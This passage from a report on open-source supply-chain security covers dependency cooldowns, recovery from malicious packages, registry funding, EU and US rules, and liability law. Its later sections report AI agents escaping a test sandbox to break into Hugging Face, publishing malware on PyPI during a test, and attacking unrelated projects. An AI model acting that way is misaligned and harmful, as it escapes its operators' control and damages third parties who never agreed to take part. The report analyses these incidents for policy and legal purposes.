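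Another proposal, from quad's post *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*, is to release each version to users in stages. Fewer people would then receive a bad release before anyone discovers the problem, though some still would.

### When AI finds the holes

Two of the assumed values, *V* and *h*, are probably rising. AI tools find flaws that people had missed for years, as they have at curl, and each flaw needs a fix that users have to install. Robinson and colleagues report that the average vulnerable package on npm had contained its flaw for almost five years before a fix appeared, so many old flaws probably remain to be found.

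In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but it was unclear how much the model helped in practice with finding them.

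Exploiting a flaw means turning it into a working attack, so Epoch AI's finding is mainly a reason to expect a higher *h*. If *V* and *h* both triple, the risk from waiting rises ninefold. A three-day cooldown without an exemption then gives a total of 0.012 + 0.54 = 0.552, slightly worse than not waiting. With a perfect exemption, the total stays at 0.012. Letting security fixes skip the wait therefore matters more as AI gets better at hacking.

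Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start, but a fix protects only the people who install it. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 832 vulnerabilities in Java packages. Projects that depended on these packages installed a fix in 1,677 cases, 85.3% of them after the flaw was public. The median time from a fix's release to its installation was 10.4 days with Dependabot's routine updates on and 110.6 days without Dependabot.

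Projects that use Dependabot may be better maintained in other ways, so Dependabot may not account for the whole difference. But a three-day cooldown is short compared with a delay of over 100 days. A project that turned off automatic updates for fear of malware would probably take far longer to update than one that kept them and added a cooldown.

An exemption works only if somebody says that a release fixes a flaw, and maintainers often don't say so at first. In 361 of the 832 cases, nothing public about the fix revealed that it concerned security. On npm, a vulnerability becomes public about 19 days after its fix, on average, so a seven-day cooldown has normally ended by then. But attackers may not wait for the announcement. They could use an AI model to compare each new release with the previous one and recognise an unannounced fix on its first day. No exemption would apply, and users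 would stay exposed until the cooldown ended, which is a good reason to prefer a three-day cooldown to a seven-day one.

For the booking page, a sensible rule is to wait three days before installing routine updates and to install a confirmed security fix the same day, after trying it in a sandbox. The rule belongs in the package manager's settings, where the agent can't change it. The leap-day fix can wait like any other routine update, except at the end of February in a leap year.

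### Recovering from a bad release

Suppose the developer of the booking page learns that a package installed yesterday was malicious. Removing the package isn't enough, because its code may already have run and copied every credential it could read. The order of the next steps matters.

1. **Isolate.** Disconnect the machine from the network, and stop any agents and build pipelines that used the package. If the malware is still running, it can steal the new credentials as well.
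2. **Preserve evidence.** Copy the disk, the lockfile, the downloaded package and the logs before cleaning anything. The registry may delete the package, and pipelines often delete old logs. Without these records, nobody can work out later what the malware could reach.
3. **Replace credentials.** Work from a clean machine. List everything the infected one could read, not just what the malware is known to have taken, and cancel each old credential as well as creating a new one. Cline created trouble for itself by deleting the wrong token. Then look for anything the attacker may have added, such as new tokens, accounts or trusted publishers.
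4. **Rebuild.** Reinstall the machine instead of trying to clean it. Go back to a lockfile from before the attack, empty every cache, and build again from reviewed source. Withdraw anything the project published while the machine was infected.
5. **Notify.** Tell users which versions were affected, when they were available and what to do. Tell the registry and the package's maintainers too. State what is still unknown, because early findings are often wrong.

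The fourth step includes caches because a bad package can remain available after the registry removes it. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found more than 4,500 malicious packages on PyPI's mirrors, the servers that keep copies of it. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) found that Go's download service could still supply malicious modules after their repositories had disappeared from GitHub. A company that keeps its own store of packages should search it for the bad version too.

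### The credential that Grafana Labs missed

Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was one of the companies that installed the malicious TanStack packages. The malware ran on the company's build machines at 19:21 UTC on 11 May 2026 and leaked credentials. Grafana Labs replaced all the credentials it believed were affected, but now says it missed one because the information it had at the time suggested it had found them all.

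Exactly 60 hours later, an attacker used an automated account called `grafana-delivery-bot` to make the first malicious change. That afternoon the attacker began copying the company's repositories, and eventually took all of them, including private ones. The security team learned of this on 16 May, two days after the first change, from a ransom demand that the company didn't pay.

Cancelling whole groups of credentials is safer than going through a list of those known to be stolen, because it is easy to miss one in a long list. In an invented example, if a company has 200 credentials to replace and handles each correctly 99% of the time, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%.

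Grafana Labs did this the second time. Within four hours of confirming the break-in, it suspended every application connected to its GitHub account, and by late the next day it had replaced or suspended all the credentials the attacker might have reached. It then stopped all non-critical code changes for more than a week. Before work on a repository could resume, people had to review it fully and move it to short-lived credentials with narrow permissions.

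Grafana Labs also scanned 1,200 repositories for tampering and checked 280 connected applications. Mandiant, an outside security firm, found no evidence that anyone had altered the code that reaches users. Only after its first assessment did the company discover that the stolen repositories also contained business contacts' names and email addresses, so it had more people to notify than it had first thought.

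## Deciding who pays for checking and who is liable

After the TanStack attack, Grafana Labs could pay an outside firm to look for tampering. The maintainer of the date package has no budget for that, because the package earns nothing. The maintainer has been spending unpaid time reviewing patches, approving releases and reading vulnerability reports.

### Free code without a warranty

Open-source licences let anyone use the code without paying, but the author promises nothing. The widely used MIT licence offers software "as is" and rules out claims against the author for any damage. A company that builds its business on the date package therefore owes the maintainer no payment and has no claim against them if the package mishandles 29 February.

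This arrangement works better for writing code than for checking it. Suppose 10,000 companies use the date package, a proper check of each release costs $500, and the check reduces each company's expected losses by $1. The check is worth $10,000 in total, but no company will spend $500 to save itself $1. If they all checked separately, they would spend $5 million on each release. One check with a published result would be enough, but every company would rather somebody else paid for it.

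The work therefore tends to fall to whoever feels responsible. In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers on behalf of business customers, 60% of maintainers said they were unpaid. Before the Heartbleed bug, the foundation behind OpenSSL typically received about $2,000 a year in donations.

Neglect can create far more work later. OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026), an open letter from organisations that run or support registries, estimates that dealing with the Log4j flaw took about 10% of a year's security work across companies.

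### What registries cost

The same letter forecasts that registries will serve over 10 trillion downloads in 2026, more than a billion an hour. They run mainly on donated hosting, small paid teams and unpaid volunteers. The letter puts the cost at millions of dollars a year but doesn't break it down by registry. For comparison, the infrastructure for Drupal, a free program for building websites, costs roughly $3 million a year, according to its founder's blog, dri.es.

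PyPI is gaining nearly 900 packages a day. Spending ten minutes checking each one would take about 150 hours a day, or 19 people working eight hours every day of the week, and that wouldn't cover new versions of existing packages.

Alpha-Omega's *The Economics of Package Registries and Why It Matters* explains that registries spend most of their money on staying online and dealing with abuse, which leaves little for preventing attacks. Alpha-Omega, an open-source security fund backed by Amazon, Citi, Google and Microsoft, reports that registries identified more than 845,000 malicious packages between 2019 and early 2025, and that the median removal took almost 39 hours. The hijacked releases behind the cooldown calculation were usually removed within a few hours, probably because they were releases of well-known packages, which more people watch.

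### Ways to pay for checking

| Who pays | What the money suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Maintenance that nobody can sell | Each country can leave it to the others |
| Heavy users of registries | Registry staff and security | Users can avoid many kinds of charge |
| AI companies, through grants and model access | Finding and fixing flaws | The company chooses the projects and can stop at any time |
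| Customers of curated packages | Thorough checks of popular packages | Other users may get no benefit |

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency is an example of public funding. It has put more than €20 million into open-source projects since 2022, including curl.

Charging a thousandth of a cent per download would raise $100 million a year from 10 trillion downloads. But Michael Winser, who co-founded Alpha-Omega, warns that companies would avoid the charge by keeping their own copies. Companies could also share subscriptions. Charging maintainers might drive them to weaker registries.

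Companies that keep their own copies of packages reduce the registry's bandwidth bill. They don't reduce the work of recovering stolen accounts and investigating malware, as Sonatype, which runs the main Java registry, Maven Central, points out in *Walking the Walk on Package Registry Sustainability*. A flat yearly fee for businesses therefore looks better than a charge per download. Winser wants companies to treat the fee as an ordinary operating cost instead of a donation, according to an article quoted in Slashdot's *Open Source Registries Don't Have Enough Money To Implement Basic Security*. The registries want to keep access free for individuals.

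Alpha-Omega has awarded over $20 million in more than 70 grants since 2022. Its annual budget of a little over $7 million would cover the assessment of vulnerability reports for about ten projects with curl's workload. Assessing curl's reports took roughly 30 hours of work a day in October, which would cost about $657,000 a year at an assumed $60 an hour.

AI companies can also give maintainers access to their models, as Anthropic did for selected organisations through Project Glasswing. Aniszczyk and colleagues describe a divide between developers who can afford AI tools and those who can't, and warn that one task can use up a whole budget. Free access would narrow that divide, but it wouldn't give maintainers more time. If a scanner finds 45 problems in an afternoon, somebody still has to read the reports, so a grant should pay for people as well as computing.

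Chainguard, the company behind Wolfi, sells packages it has rebuilt from source. Its customers get a supplier they can hold to a contract. Everyone else benefits only if Chainguard passes its fixes back to the original projects.

Charging businesses fees looks like the best way to fund registries, because companies cause much of the cost. Public money suits widely used packages that nobody can sell. An obscure package may get no money from either source, so a company that relies on one should consider paying its maintainer or having an employee review each release and publish the results.

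### Who must report under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act makes whoever sells a product responsible for its security, including the security of its free components. McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the Act covers hardware and software on the EU market that connects, directly or indirectly, to another device or a network. The Act distinguishes manufacturers from open-source stewards, which are organisations that give lasting support to free software intended for commercial use. The first three rows of the table below follow examples from Open Source Solutions.

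| Who | Likely status | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| A company that sells a plugin | Manufacturer | All of them |
| A company that distributes other people's software under its own brand | Manufacturer | All of them, including for flaws in code it didn't write |
| A foundation that supports a project businesses use | Steward | A written security policy, cooperation with authorities and some reporting |
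| A volunteer who publishes free code and doesn't try to profit from it | Neither | None |

A volunteer can accept donations without becoming a manufacturer, provided they aren't trying to make a profit. The Act therefore probably doesn't cover the date package's maintainer, but they would become a manufacturer if they sold a paid version.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, according to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. TechTarget describes an actively exploited vulnerability as a flaw that somebody has used in a real attack. Severe incidents include malicious code getting into a product. Stewards must also report these events to the extent that they are involved in developing the product.

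The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the event and a fuller notification within 72 hours. itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) also lists a 14-day deadline for the final report on a vulnerability, counted from the day a fix is available. The final report on a severe incident is due a month after the fuller notification.

Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that manufacturers must report even on products they no longer support, though they don't have to search those products for flaws. If attackers begin to exploit a library in a device sold in 2021, the manufacturer must report this within 24 hours of finding out.

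Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. From then on, manufacturers will need an SBOM for each product and must choose components carefully, including free ones. If they find a flaw in a component, they must tell its maintainer and share any fix they have written. This could bring the date package's maintainer more reports, but some should come with working code. A company may also send the maintainer a security questionnaire, which a volunteer is free to ignore or charge for.

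Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform* concludes that the fines appear to apply only from December 2027, so late reports may go unpunished until then. A correction in July 2025 changed the text on stewards' fines, so foundations should read the corrected version.

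### What US agencies ask of suppliers

The United States has moved the other way. Federal agencies used to have to get a signed form from software suppliers confirming that the suppliers followed certain secure practices. The White House budget office ended that requirement on 23 January 2026, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). Agencies may still use the form, and each decides whether to ask for an SBOM. The office advises agencies that want an SBOM for a cloud service to ask for one that covers the system as it actually runs, according to Mondaq's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*.

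The budget office argued that the common form had kept agencies from setting requirements to suit their own needs. The argument has some merit, because a signed form did not prove that the supplier's statements were true. But suppliers had a reason to check before signing, because a false statement put them at legal risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) says that some agencies may stop asking for such statements, while others may write their own forms. Suppliers could then have more paperwork than before.

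### When an agent attacks a stranger

These rules deal with people who sell software. They don't settle who should pay when an agent attacks a project its operator never chose, as happened in the UK AI Security Institute's test, or publishes malware on PyPI, as happened in Anthropic's test.

Most of the legal analysis so far concerns a third case. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test sandbox and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) note in *AI Gone Rogue* that no person had told the models to do this. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* concludes that the main US hacking law would probably prohibit the same acts by a human.

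But that law requires intent, and no court has decided how to establish intent when a program breaks in by itself, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. An appeals court ruled in August that Amazon was unlikely to win a hacking claim over Perplexity's shopping agents. Those agents were acting for human users, so the ruling is a poor guide to the other cases. Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in Britain too, where the 1990 hacking law may not cover someone who carelessly releases a dangerous agent.

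Civil law looks more promising for victims. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that existing rules could support claims. He pointed to the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices and to state tort law, which lets people claim compensation for wrongful harm.

The operator is probably the easiest party to hold liable. The AI Security Institute was both operator and evaluator, and it could have prevented the attack by isolating the test. In the PyPI case, Anthropic was operator, evaluator and developer. Irregular, which built that exercise, might also be liable for failing to notice the open connection.

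A developer is harder to blame when someone else runs its model, because both parties affect what the model does. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, quotes a researcher who considers it unsettled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm. Even so, the Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules.

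The registry is the least likely to pay. PyPI only hosted the package and removed it within about an hour. US law (Section 230) generally protects online services from claims over what users upload, and EU law protects hosts that act quickly once they know of something illegal. A registry that ignored a clear warning would be in a weaker position. The victim can also become a defendant, since a security company that leaves working credentials within reach of the malware it tests might face claims from its customers.

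The EU's revised product liability directive covers software sold from 9 December 2026, and claimants don't have to prove carelessness. But only individuals can claim, so a hacked company can't use it. The Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses renewed calls for AI liability rules, which arose partly because recent incidents happened during testing, before any product was on sale.

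### Negligence and strict liability

Tort claims usually depend on negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. A well-known American test compares the cost of a precaution, *B*, with the expected harm it would prevent. If a precaution lowers the probability of a loss *L* by *P*, leaving it out is careless when

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose cutting off a test's internet access costs $2,000 in labor and lowers the chance of a $1 million break-in by one percentage point. This precaution prevents $10,000 of expected harm, so a careful operator would take it. If a break-in happens anyway, the victim bears the loss.

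Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. American courts apply this rule to blasting with dynamite, which can throw debris somewhere unexpected even when everyone takes care. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues for applying it to advanced AI too. Strict liability also means victims don't have to prove what went wrong inside a test when the company holds all the records.

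Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, prefers negligence because it better accounts for the benefits a risky activity brings to others. A company that must pay for all the harm its model causes, but can't charge for all the benefit it brings, may hold back something useful.

Four American proposals would settle some of these questions, but none is law. One is a bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*), and another is Representative Trahan's draft CLAIM Act (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from AI, has written a model bill. The fourth is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, rate as the strongest of three recent bills on advanced AI.

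| Proposal | Who would be liable | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Murphy | Developers and operators | Hacking by agents, where the design or the deployment was reckless |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm by their agents, with easier claims for third parties |
| Future of Life Institute | Every developer of advanced AI that contributed to the model | Catastrophic harm, with no need to prove a defect |
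| SAFE AI Act | Developers | Unintended actions that their models take against third parties |

The SAFE AI Act fits the attack on the open-source project best, because nobody intended the attack and its target was a third party. The Future of Life Institute's bill almost certainly wouldn't apply, because the harm was far from catastrophic. Under the SAFE AI Act, Anthropic might have to pay even though the AI Security Institute had switched off the safeguards. That would give developers a strong reason to restrict who may run a model without safeguards, but operators could have less reason to be careful unless developers could recover some of the money from them. Most of the draft Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

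### What liability could do to volunteers

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues that liability gives companies a reason to look for dangers before they release a model. Liability also seems fair to the maintainers whom agents attack, since they never agreed to take part in a test.

Lawsuits are a poor remedy for small losses, though. A maintainer who spends six hours fending off an agent won't hire a lawyer over it, even if thousands of others have the same problem. Fines and duties to report incidents work better in such cases.

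The main fear is that the same rules will apply to people who give code away. A volunteer who earns nothing from a package has no reason to accept even a small risk of a ruinous lawsuit, and could delete the package instead. In 2023 the Python Software Foundation warned that an early draft of the Cyber Resilience Act could make the foundation liable for any product containing Python code. Such protests helped bring about the final Act's lighter rules for stewards and its exemption for volunteers. Ramakrishnan's argument applies even more strongly to volunteers, because they can't charge for any of the good their code does.

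An exemption for publishing free code shouldn't cover running an agent. Whoever set up the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh may well have been a hobbyist, but running an agent on other people's projects puts them at risk in a way that publishing a package doesn't, and the person running the agent can most easily stop it.

Liability could also give a few large companies more power. If following the rules costs $200,000 a year, that is a fifth of the revenue of a company earning $1 million, but only 0.0002% for one earning $100 billion. Open-source infrastructure is already moving to large companies because of cost. In February 2026 GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux, began sending some of its download traffic to GitHub to save money, so Microsoft, which owns GitHub, now pays part of GNOME's download costs.

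This problem is hardest for open models. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years, including harm from versions that other people have altered. The developer can't recall the weights or stop somebody from removing the safeguards. That is a good reason for caution before publishing a dangerous model, but the liability could also persuade companies not to publish any models. Maintainers would then have to rely on a few hosted models to write and check their code, and would miss the flaws that those models miss.
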